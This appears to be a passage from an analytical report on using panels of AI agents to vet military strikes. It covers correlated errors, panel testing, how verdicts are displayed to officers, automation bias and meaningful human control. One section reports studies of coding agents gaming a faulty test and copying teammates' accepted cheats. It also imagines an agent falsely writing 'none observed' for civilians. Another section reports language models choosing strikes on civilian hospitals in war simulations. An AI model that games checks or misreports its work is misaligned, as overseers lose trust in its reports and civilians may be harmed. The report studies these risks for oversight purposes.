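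Adding agents can even increase errors. Suppose one file in five is misleading, and each agent is right 90% of the time on sound files but only 40% of the time on misleading ones, for an overall accuracy of 80%. If the agents' errors are independent within each kind of file, a majority of three is wrong in 15.2% of cases, compared with 10.4% if their errors were fully independent. Five agents reduce this to 14.3%, but with more agents the error rate rises again towards 20%, because a very large panel gets nearly every sound file right and nearly every misleading one wrong. Condorcet's theorem doesn't apply to the misleading files, even though errors are independent within that group, because it also requires each agent to be right more often than wrong.

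Li and Hai model shared errors by giving each agent a hidden score for every case. Part of the score is common to all the agents and part is the agent's own, and the agent approves if the total falls on the right side of a cut-off. The latent correlation, ρ, is the common part's share of the variation in scores. With ρ at 0.6, their model gives these error rates for the warehouse panel:

| Approvals needed | False approvals, independent errors | False refusals, independent errors | False approvals, ρ = 0.6 | False refusals, ρ = 0.6 |
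|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 48.8% | 0.8% | 36.6% | 6.4% |
| Two | 10.4% | 10.4% | 17.0% | 17.0% |
| Three | 0.8% | 48.8% | 6.4% | 36.6% |

Unanimity now blocks fewer permissible strikes but approves eight times as many impermissible ones. It becomes better than majority rule once κ exceeds about 1.8, rather than 4 as it would if errors were independent. So with κ at 2.5, a designer who assumes independence will choose majority rule when unanimity would be better. Once κ exceeds about 10, rather than 64 under independence, even three approvals do not justify a strike without further evidence.

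Adding more agents helps only a little. Li and Hai give the error rate of an infinitely large panel with majority voting as Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√ρ), where *p* is each agent's accuracy, ρ is the correlation between agents, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of the bell curve to the left of a point. At an accuracy of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.6, one agent is wrong 20% of the time, three are wrong 17% of the time, and adding more agents of the same kind can't bring the error rate below about 14%.

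A check whose errors are independent of the agents' errors can help much more than another agent's vote. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows that passing such a check multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by the chance that the check passes a correct answer divided by the chance that it passes a wrong one. For a check that is right 80% of the time, this multiplier is four. If two of the correlated agents have approved the warehouse strike, approval by the third multiplies the odds by only about 1.4. Confirmation from a new drone flight that is right 80% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated to the file, multiplies them by four.

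Li and Hai also show that full agreement can be a sign of shared error. Agents may err together more often on impermissible cases than on permissible ones, for example if decoys fool all of them while real ammunition stores usually leave one agent in doubt. In one of their nine-agent examples, nine approvals are weaker evidence than eight. A threshold rule cannot account for this because it accepts nine approvals whenever it accepts eight.

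### How many votes a panel is worth

A simpler measure is the effective number of votes, which is how many independent votes would carry as much information as the panel's correlated ones. The formula is

*effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)φ)*

where φ is the average correlation between pairs of agents' errors. If φ is 0, *n* agents are worth *n* votes, and if φ is 1, they are worth one. φ compares the agents' records of right and wrong answers directly, so it is usually smaller than Li and Hai's ρ. For agents that are right 80% of the time, a ρ of 0.6 corresponds to a φ of about 0.37, which makes the three warehouse agents worth about 1.7 votes.

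*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine language models from seven developers. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and said whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that 100 human readers gave most often. The average φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than about 2.6.

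The panel was right 72.0% of the time, about as often as the best single model (71.8%). Nine judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time if their errors had been independent. On two similar sets of questions, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, but identifying the best model requires questions with known answers.

When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when they were split. If their errors had been independent, only about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong, rather than 9.1%. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings, because many of the sentence pairs also divide human readers. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the readers agreed.

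Using models from different developers did not prevent shared errors. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from two different developers. When Kohli kept only the best model from each developer, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93, apparently because the best models tended to fail on the same hard questions. Giving more weight to the more accurate models hardly helped either.

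Kohli recommends caution when a panel is worth less than half its nominal number of votes. This test is too lenient for small panels. With the same average correlation (φ) of 0.391, three agents would be worth 1.68 votes, or 56% of the nominal three, so they would pass. A three-agent panel fails only if φ is above 0.5.

### Choosing a threshold from measured votes

Li and Hai tested their approach on 28 language models, which cast 174,384 votes to approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Asking one model several times barely helped. The median latent correlation between its answers was 1.00, and taking the majority of three answers reduced the loss by only 0.001. Between openly downloadable models from different families, the latent correlation averaged about 0.58 on items they should have approved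 and 0.60 on items they should have rejected.

The eight commercial models seem to have been even more alike. Their average correlation was 0.90 on false claims and 0.78 on false answers to the misconception questions, though few pairs had votes that varied enough to measure it. This is worrying because an armed force would probably want the strongest commercial models.

Li and Hai estimated error rates and correlations from the odd-numbered items, chose thresholds, and tested them on the even-numbered ones. They used panels of three to nine agents and values of κ from 0.25 to 4. Multiplied by 100, the average losses were:

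| Method | Loss on the even-numbered items |
|---|---|
| Majority rule | 60.25 |
| Threshold chosen using κ, assuming independent errors | 52.50 |
| Threshold chosen using κ and the measured correlations | 50.77 |

Taking account of κ provided about four-fifths of the improvement, and measuring correlations provided the rest. A unit with no time to study shared errors can therefore gain a lot by working out its κ. But if κ is much higher than 4, as it may well be for strikes, both methods will often lead to a unanimity rule. Measuring correlations is then useful mainly for finding out how much protection unanimity actually gives.

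Predictions that used the measured correlations accounted for 96.7% of the variation in losses on the even-numbered items, compared with 84.0% when Li and Hai assumed independence. But both halves came from the same four tasks, so the result does not show that correlations measured on one kind of question apply to another.

Making agents reason before voting may not reduce shared errors. It lowered the correlation among openly downloadable models on some of Li and Hai's tasks, but Kohli found that it raised the correlation from 0.391 to 0.456. Larger panels did not always do better either. When Li and Hai increased panels from three members to 25, the loss fell on three tasks but rose slightly on the mathematical solutions, where many of the smaller models were little better than chance.

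### Single models in simulated wars

None of those tasks resembles targeting. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 in 90 simulated air conflicts, 30 per model. The same model controlled all six countries in a conflict. In each of 14 turns, it chose up to three actions per country from a list of 30, which included strikes on military sites, on sites with both military and civilian uses, and on purely civilian sites such as hospitals and refugee camps.

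LLaMA chose at least one civilian target in two-thirds of its conflicts, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in about a sixth. They averaged 3.47, 1.50 and 0.90 civilian strikes per conflict, out of at most 252 actions. The models differed much less on sites with mixed uses, such as ports and power stations, which they hit an average of 14.8 to 17.4 times per conflict. So replacing one model with another might change how often a panel makes flagrant errors without much affecting how it treats ambiguous targets.

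The models sometimes chose the hospital even though the list of actions named it as a civilian hospital. These errors also differ from misidentifying a target, such as mistaking a school for a warehouse. A test of factual accuracy would not detect this fault, because an agent could identify every building correctly and still recommend an unlawful strike.

The models chose more harmful strikes as the conflicts went on. The study assigned each civilian or mixed-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on past attacks, and the average for the chosen strikes rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. An agent tested only on separate cases might therefore look safer than it would be after hours of continuous use.

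The figures are weak evidence of how often models would choose such targets in war. Half the actions on the list were strikes, which may have made the models more likely to attack, and there were no human players for comparison. The three models are also old, and they were choosing actions for a country, whereas an adjudicator agent reviews someone else's proposal.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

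Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task properly.

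When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Catching a cheat did not reliably stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated, even though it was nearly always marked as rejected. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came before the system accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled, compared with 82% when the same cheat was marked as accepted.

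Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Still, the choice of developer isn't a reliable safeguard. In another study Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

Agents on a targeting panel could face a similar temptation. Suppose the panel's software rejects any verdict that leaves the field for civilian presence blank, and the latest images do not show the yard. An honest agent reports that it cannot tell whether civilians are present. Another writes "none observed", and the software accepts the verdict. If later agents can see this in a shared log, some may start doing the same. Vaid studied only programming tasks, and usually planted the first cheat, so we don't know how often this would happen on a panel. But the experiments show that agents can follow a rule when tested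 separately and then break it once they can see each other's work.

A permanent record of past verdicts might make a panel more like a responsible group agent, but it can also spread one agent's bad habit to the others. It is safer to keep the full record for human reviewers and hide earlier verdicts, and whether anyone accepted them, from agents that have not yet voted.

### Testing a panel

A unit could test the warehouse panel as follows:

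1. Collect cases with known answers, including both permissible and impermissible strikes. Some should have misleading files, with old images, wrong coordinates or decoys.
2. Give each agent the files, tools and answer format that it would have in use, and record its first vote before it sees any other agent's.
3. Calculate each agent's false approval and false refusal rates. Measure the error correlations separately for permissible and impermissible cases, and examine every case that all the agents got wrong.
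4. Have the commanders who will answer for the strikes set a plausible range for κ before they see the results.
5. Use half the cases to choose a threshold. Then use the other half to compare it with majority rule, with the best single agent and with refusing every strike.
6. Repeat the test with long runs of cases, with the shared records that the agents would see in use, and with a planted bad verdict. Test again whenever a developer changes a model.

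An easier answer format can make a model look more reliable than it is. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The best model answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness when writing its own answers. The two scores measure different things, so the gap is not simply a fall in accuracy. But only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct, so a unit that wants verdicts with legal reasons should not rely on a multiple-choice test.

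Kohli found that the effective number of votes stabilized after about 200 items. Showing that false approvals are rare takes more items. If a panel approves none of 300 impermissible strikes, the usual statistical rule supports claiming a false approval rate below about 1%, but only for cases like those in the test. Very accurate agents are also hard to check for shared errors, because they make too few mistakes to compare.

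The larger obstacle is finding cases from war with reliable answers. Exercises and reconstructed strikes can expose an agent that ignores signs of civilians, such as washing lines, or approves attacks on hospitals, but the enemy in an exercise does not invent new decoys to fool the panel. Past strikes are closer to what the panel will face, but investigators learn the truth about only some of them, and they rarely learn what was inside a building that nobody attacked. The false refusal rate and the share of impermissible proposals therefore remain uncertain, and κ depends on that share.

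The labels may also contain the panel's mistakes. If the investigators rely on the same outdated database as the agents, they may record a school as an ammunition store, and the test will mark all three agents correct for approving the strike. To find such errors, a unit needs evidence from outside the targeting process, such as site visits and interviews with survivors. Unless the unit checks enough cases this way, it can use the tests to reject a bad panel but cannot give the officer a trustworthy error rate for war.

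## Presenting the verdicts to the officer who decides

Even when a panel is well tested, the officer sees its votes on a screen that someone has to design. The screen could show one combined answer, the vote count, or each agent's reasons, or it could show nothing unless the agents disagree. In the warehouse case, two agents approved the strike and the third objected because of the washing lines. Each design would give the officer a different impression of these verdicts.

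### What a vote count means

If three agents are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right in 51.2% of cases, all three are wrong in 0.8%, and they disagree in the remaining 48%. A unanimous verdict is right 98.5% of the time, but a two-to-one majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single agent. This is because two opposing votes from equally accurate agents cancel out, which leaves the officer with one agent's worth of evidence.

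These figures average over approvals and refusals. Suppose, as before, that one proposal in five is impermissible. A two-to-one approval is then right 94% of the time, but a two-to-one refusal is right only half the time, because permissible proposals are four times as common as impermissible ones and so account for many of the refusals. A screen that showed "80% reliable" beside every divided vote would understate the reliability of approvals and overstate that of refusals. If a false approval is ten times as bad as a false refusal, even odds are still a good reason not to strike, but also to take another look at the building.

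Larger panels disagree more often, even as their majorities become more reliable. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often a user will see a split, which they define as at least two advisers on each side. For *n* independent advisers who are each right with probability *p* and wrong with probability *q*, the chance of a split is

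*1 − pⁿ − qⁿ − nqpⁿ⁻¹ − npqⁿ⁻¹*

A split among the advisers, with at least two on each side, does not necessarily mean the panel is faulty. If 20 advisers are each independently right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet the user sees a split 61% of the time.

If each adviser is less than 80% accurate, splits become more common than correct majorities once the panel is large enough, which takes 14 advisers at 70% accuracy and six at 60%. At 80% or above, a correct majority is always more likely than a split. The boundary is at 80% because, in a large panel, each extra adviser multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(*pq*) and the chance of near-unanimity by roughly *p*, where *p* is each adviser's accuracy and *q* is 1 − *p*. These factors are equal when *p* is 0.8. The warehouse agents are on the boundary, but this matters little because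 a panel of three can't have two members on each side. A designer also can't use the boundary to decide when to stop adding agents, since the majority keeps improving on either side of it.

When agents' errors are correlated, the agents agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. The table compares independent errors with the shared errors in Li and Hai's model, again using a correlation of 0.6.

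| Per 1,000 cases | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agents disagree | 480 | 302 |
| Agents disagree and the majority is wrong | 96 | 106 |
| Agents are unanimous | 520 | 698 |
| Agents are unanimous and wrong | 8 | 64 |

When the agents share errors, a unanimous verdict is wrong about 9% of the time, compared with 1.5% when they don't. The officer cannot tell which case applies, because the display looks the same whether three agents checked the building separately or all trusted the same old photograph.

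### How people respond to one AI adviser

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two simulated drone-strike experiments, one with 135 people in a laboratory and one with 423 online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians and shown for 650 milliseconds. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot warned them that it could be wrong, but it actually agreed or disagreed at random.

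When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. Accuracy fell from 72.1% for their first answers to 53.8% after the robot disagreed in the first experiment, and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. When the robot agreed, those who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement carried no information. Making the robot less human hardly reduced reversals. In the second experiment, people reversed 67.9% of the time for an animated humanoid and 65.1% for a machine that gave its verdict in a text box.

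"Overtrust" is a slightly harsh word for this. Participants were unsure of their own answers, could not look at the symbol again, and never learned who had been right. It is reasonable to change your mind if the other party seems more capable, and participants in the second experiment rated the robot as more capable than themselves. But an officer is often in a similar position, since nobody may ever find out what was inside the warehouse.

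People rely less on advice when they have something to check it against. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within seven or ten seconds. Participants then usually received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer, which they did in 23% of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% among those with a little more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. This fits the idea that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, the rate counts corrected answers as well as new mistakes, and participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in unhurried practice, barely better than guessing.

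*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education who had taken the same test in the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the survey group. Those percentages seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. The estimates for only the rounds with wrong advice, adjusted for differences such as practice scores, are 8.3% and 18.2%.

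Military training may explain the difference, but the study can't show that it does, because the cadets had volunteered for the test and took it in 2025, three years after the public. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure is hard to interpret. If only half the rounds had correct advice, as the design suggests, it implies that people kept their original answer in about nine out of ten of those rounds, and many of those answers were probably right already.

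Researchers have blamed opposite biases for the same disaster. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. French and Lindsay (2022) write in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making* that the ship's Aegis system mistook the airliner for a fighter and that nobody in the command crew disagreed. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the airliner correctly and the crew rejected the identification. The two accounts can't both be right, so the case is poor evidence for either bias until someone settles what the system reported.

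### Advice from several AI systems

The experiment closest to a panel of AI agents is in *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026). The 348 participants, recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet again. Each participant judged 50 cases, first alone and then after advice from one, three or five AI systems. Each system was right 70% of the time and gave a short written explanation with its advice.

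Three advisers helped more than one on two of the tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% for income, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% for dating. The difference for reoffending was not significant. Five advisers did not significantly beat one on any task, perhaps because three-to-two votes confused people. Participants' accuracy did not improve significantly after they saw such votes.

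When participants had three advisers, they responded very differently to unanimous and divided panels. The table covers cases where the participant's first answer differed from the majority's.

| Task | Switched to a correct majority: unanimous / divided | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority: unanimous / divided |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% / 46% | 21% / 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% / 31% | 42% / 75% |
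| Dating | 59% / 37% | 32% / 65% |

A single dissent made people much more willing to stand by a correct answer, but it also made them ignore more good advice. Their final accuracy in these disagreements was no better with a divided panel than with a unanimous one, and for income it was significantly worse. So a visible dissent makes people less likely to follow the majority but doesn't help them tell which side is right. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers did not assign agreement at random, and the cases on which all three systems agreed may have been easier.

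An officer could receive second opinions only on request. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, gave this option to people using an AI model to judge the sentiment of texts, in an experiment with 336 participants. Those who asked at least once relied less on the AI's wrong advice than comparable people who never saw second opinions, without rejecting more of its good advice. They benefited only when the second opinions agreed with the AI fairly often. If second opinions frequently contradict a model that is right, people can learn to distrust it.

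The order in which an officer receives advice may matter a good deal when judging whether civilian harm is excessive, a question that may have no right answer. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human assistant. The cadets then faced a wartime dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. They chose first alone, again after the assistant advised minimising total deaths, and a third time after the assistant advised minimising civilian deaths.

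After the first piece of advice, 30 of the 62 cadets changed position, and 28 of those 30 changed again after the second. The robot and the human assistant had about the same effect. Nearly a third of the cadets finished more protective of civilians than they had started, while only one finished less protective. Every cadet heard the advice in the same order and none reconsidered without advice, so some of these changes may have come from having another chance to think. Still, the results are a reason to show the officer conflicting moral arguments side by side, as Tossell and colleagues recommend, rather than present one agent's argument after the officer has accepted another's. No cadet saw both arguments at once, so the recommendation remains untested.

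### Choosing what to display

There is a good case for giving the officer a single combined answer. Tsuchiya and Baba cite earlier research in which averaging advice or taking a majority vote usually did better than people who chose between advisers themselves. If the question is whether a vehicle is a tank, and the panel has proved more accurate than its users, extra detail may mostly give them chances to make the answer worse. But a combined answer leaves out details such as the washing lines, and an officer who never hears of them won't know to order another drone flight to look at the yard.

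An officer who sees only a vote count can tell how divided the panel is, but not what it is divided about. A two-to-one vote to approve could mean that two agents checked recent images and the third refused because its images failed to load. It could also mean that the third was the only one that looked at the yard.

Giving each agent's reasons solves that problem if the officer can check them. The officer can check "The yard contains washing lines in this morning's image" against the image, whereas a fluent paragraph about proportionality may only make the agent sound competent. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that tools reduce automation bias most when they prompt users to verify the output themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. French and Lindsay would go further and use AI only to generate options, leaving people to choose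 between them. A panel could follow this approach by reporting the evidence for and against a strike without a verdict, though the officer would then need more time.

Showing the officer only disagreements saves the most time but is the riskiest choice. French and Lindsay describe a flight-simulator study by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, in which people with an automated aid noticed only 59% of the problems that the aid failed to announce, while people without the aid noticed 97% of them. An officer who sees an alert only when the agents disagree could likewise learn to treat the absence of an alert as clearance. Given the shared errors in the earlier table, 64 of every 1,000 cases would reach the officer with a wrong verdict and no alert.

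For a strike, the best default is probably to show the officer the agents' vote on the conclusion, with each agent's main evidence beside it and any sign of civilians at the top, whichever agent found it. Sasahara and colleagues also advise keeping a minority's warning of serious danger visible when the system gives a single reconciled answer. They propose an experiment to compare individual verdicts, verdicts with the margin and estimated confidence, and a reconciled answer with access to the full panel. It would measure users' accuracy, how well their reliance matched the evidence, and how hard they found it to reconcile the advice. No one has run it yet, so the choice of how to present the verdicts rests on indirect evidence.

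### Measuring what the officer adds

An officer may have the final say and still add almost nothing to the panel's recommendations. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to measure this. For a decision aid that gives a recommendation, their formula is

*human share = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)*

*Z* is the action taken, *Y* is the aid's recommendation, and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. *H(Z)* is an observer's uncertainty about the action before knowing the recommendation, and *H(Z | Y)* is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The share of uncertainty that remains is 0 if the recommendation determines the action and 1 if the two are unrelated.

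Suppose the panel recommends a strike in half of all cases, and the officer follows its recommendation nine times out of ten, whichever way it goes. Strikes then happen half the time, so the outcome has one bit of uncertainty. Once the observer knows the recommendation, the odds are nine to one that the officer will follow it, and 0.47 bits remain. The officer's share is therefore 47%. If the officer followed 99 recommendations in 100, the share would be 8%.

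This is a share of causal responsibility, averaged over many cases. It does not measure blame for a particular strike or the quality of the officer's contribution. An officer who ignored the panel and tossed a coin would score 100%, while one who investigated every target thoroughly and always reached the same conclusion as the panel would score zero. The model also assumes that the officer and the machine behave consistently over time, and it leaves out time pressure. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), a later demonstration, describes itself as a proof of concept.

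The measure is still useful as a warning sign. A unit could calculate it separately for unanimous and divided votes. If the officer's share is zero whenever the agents agree, the unit should find out whether the officer is checking those cases or just accepting the agents' verdict.

### Rules for using the verdicts

The officer should examine the evidence and record a provisional decision, with reasons, before seeing the panel's votes. This keeps the officer in practice. French and Lindsay worry that soldiers who leave moral decisions to machines will lose the skill of making them, and will then be less able to challenge a machine or manage without one. Recording the first judgement also lets the unit count how often officers abandon a correct answer after seeing the votes.

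Judging before seeing the advice does not make the officer immune to bad advice. Participants in the experiments by Holbrook and colleagues judged first, and most still gave way when the robot disagreed. So did many of Tsuchiya and Baba's participants when the panel was unanimous. None of these experiments included a group that saw the advice first, so they can't show whether judging first helps. Holbrook and colleagues suggest a period of deliberation before the advice arrives, or giving advice only on request. They cite a study in which measures that made people think harder reduced overtrust in AI, but the task was planning healthy meals. Requiring the officer to judge first is plausible but untested for decisions about killing.

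**Split verdicts should go to a human who can find out more.** In the warehouse case every verdict already goes to the officer, so a divided vote should trigger a further check, such as a new drone flight, a call to someone who knows the area, or review by a second officer who has not seen the first one's answer. Displaying the split is not enough, since Tsuchiya and Baba found that dissent made people more stubborn without making them more accurate. One agent's report of possible civilians should trigger the same check even if the other agents approve. If time runs out before the doubt is resolved, the default should be no strike. A medic has no such default, so a triage unit needs to decide in advance who breaks a tie.

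Whether this rule is worth the extra reviews depends on how often the agents err together. If their errors are independent, reviewing every split would mean checking 480 cases in 1,000, which would include 96 of the 104 wrong majorities. With the shared errors in the earlier table, it would mean checking 302 cases, which would include only 106 of the 170 wrong majorities. These calculations cover which cases a reviewer would see, and no experiment here tested whether the reviewer would judge them correctly. If the unit has staff to review only 50 cases in 1,000, it needs a better panel or fewer targets, because hurried reviews would defeat the purpose.

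Auditors who check only disagreements will never find the errors in unanimous verdicts, so a unit should also pick some unanimous verdicts at random, including refusals, and check them against evidence the panel did not use. In a sample of 100, it should expect one or two errors if the agents err independently and about nine if they share errors as in the table.

The rate of disagreement is an easier clue to obtain, because measuring it does not require knowing the right answers. If agents with 80% accuracy disagree in 30% of cases, instead of the 48% expected if their errors were independent, they may be making the same mistakes. Sasahara and colleagues call this shortfall a "dissent deficit". They warn that easy cases and differences in the agents' accuracy can also lower the rate, so a unit must account for these first. They have tried the idea only in simulations.

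None of these studies tested audits of unanimous verdicts with real officers. An armed force could run such a test in exercises by planting cases in which all three agents approve a strike on a building that the officer's own images show to be occupied. Some officers would judge each case before seeing the verdicts, and others would see the verdicts straight away. The force could then compare how many planted errors each group caught and how many sound verdicts each group rejected.

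## Judging whether human approval amounts to control

Planting errors in an exercise would show how many an officer catches, but not why the officer misses the rest. An officer who misses an error after having ten minutes and never opening the images has failed differently from one who had only twenty seconds. An assessor from outside the unit, such as a military lawyer or an inspector, should check whether the officer's approval gives any control over the decision before anyone treats it as a safeguard.

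Five witnesses raised this worry in the US Congress on 16 September 2026, at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), which a Democratic and a Republican member of the House hosted. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that they warned human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control. The witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none represented the Pentagon, so the hearing is better evidence of what critics fear than of how officers work. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, proposed questions for defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians.

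### Two conditions for meaningful control

Meaningful human control is the standard that humans must understand and have real influence over a use of force. The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate about autonomous weapons in 2013. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more precisely with two conditions. The first, tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The second, tracing, is that the system's actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and knows that they may have to answer for it.

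A landmine fails the tracking condition because it responds to weight and not to who is stepping on it. An assessor could test the warehouse panel by adding a clear photograph of children in the yard to the file. If the panel still approves the strike and the photograph never reaches the officer's screen, the process is not responding to the most important reason against the strike.

Neither condition mentions approval. A weapon could in principle meet both while firing on its own, and an officer's signature on every order doesn't guarantee that either is met. The person at the end of the trace might instead be a colonel who studied the panel's test results and authorised its use. That could satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, but it wouldn't make the officer's signature an additional check.

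The conditions also come in degrees, and the two philosophers give no pass mark. An assessor needs something easier to observe.

### Five tests for an assessor

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) quotes Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, who requires that whoever verifies a target and initiates lethal force has enough time to deliberate, is well trained and informed, and is accountable for the decision. These requirements suggest starting with whether the approving officer had enough time, information and understanding. An assessor should also check whether the officer has the power to refuse, and whether records show that the officer has ever refused.

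To test the officer's access to information, the assessor can take twenty past cases and compare everything the unit held on each with what the officer could see. In the warehouse case, the officer might have been able to open that morning's image of the yard, or might have had only the file that an orchestrating agent wrote. If the image was available but took eleven clicks to find, the assessor should count how often officers found it.

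Training certificates are weak evidence that an officer understands the panel. A better test is to give the officer a mix of sound and misleading files, like those used to test the panel, and ask which ones the panel is likely to get wrong. An officer who does no better than chance doesn't know when to distrust the panel.

The power to refuse has to work in practice. An officer who can approve with one click but must write a two-page justification for each refusal will feel pressure to approve by the end of a shift. The assessor should also check what happens to refused strikes. If headquarters can send a refused strike to a second officer and then a third, and each of the three independently refuses unlawful strikes 80% of the time, nearly half of the unlawful strikes (1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%) will eventually be approved.

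The officer's record of refusals is the easiest evidence to collect. Suppose again that one proposal in five is impermissible and that the agents share errors to the degree assumed earlier, so that a majority vote approves 17% of impermissible strikes and 83% of permissible ones. About 4.9% of the strikes the panel approves will then be impermissible, or about ten in every 200. If the officer refused none of 200 approved strikes, at least one impermissible strike almost certainly got through.

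If a commander responded to this calculation by setting a quota for refusals, the quota would only produce arbitrary ones. A low refusal rate can also have an innocent cause, such as analysts withdrawing doubtful proposals before the officer sees them. So the assessor should use the record to decide which cases to reopen, and then check whether the officer refused the right ones.

### A time budget

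The durations in this example are invented. An officer on an eight-hour shift has six hours to review cases after breaks, handovers and calls. For each case, the officer spends four minutes reading the file, looking at the images and recording a provisional decision, then another minute reading the panel's votes and evidence. If the vote is split, the officer spends 15 more minutes on a further check. With the shared errors assumed earlier, the agents disagree in about 30% of cases, so the average case takes about 9.5 minutes.

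| Verdicts in the shift | Time for each | What the officer can do |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 9.7 minutes | Read every file and follow up every split |
| 72 | 5 minutes | Read every file but follow up nothing |
| 240 | 90 seconds | Less than half of the first reading |

A unit that sends 80 verdicts per shift would need three officers to review them properly. The average rate also doesn't show when verdicts arrive close together. Ten verdicts that arrive within one hour need 95 minutes of work, even if the rest of the night is quiet.

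Anyone who measures a panel by the time it saves could misread these figures. If the agents' errors were independent, they would disagree in 48% of cases, and the officer could handle only 29 verdicts in the shift. The panel with shared errors seems more efficient because its agents agree more often, including when they are all wrong.

An assessor can replace the invented durations with real ones from the system's logs, measuring for each case the time between the officer opening the file and deciding. If that time is the same for a shed in a field as for an apartment block, the officer is probably not deliberating about either.

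### What the official standards require

None of the main official standards sets a minimum review time. They also differ in whether they cover a panel that only gives advice.

US Directive 3000.09, last updated in 2023, requires that weapon systems allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The standard is judgment rather than control, and US officials have long treated "appropriate" as a flexible term. The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, so it may not apply to a panel of AI agents that only sends text to an officer.

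The directive may soon change. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst noted that the Pentagon wanted to raise its autonomous warfare group's budget from $225 million to $55 billion in one year, and asked whether the rules were keeping pace. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, replied that the directive "absolutely needs updating", citing the threat from adversaries and lessons from the war with Iran. He also expected such policies to change more often and to allow for different levels of risk.

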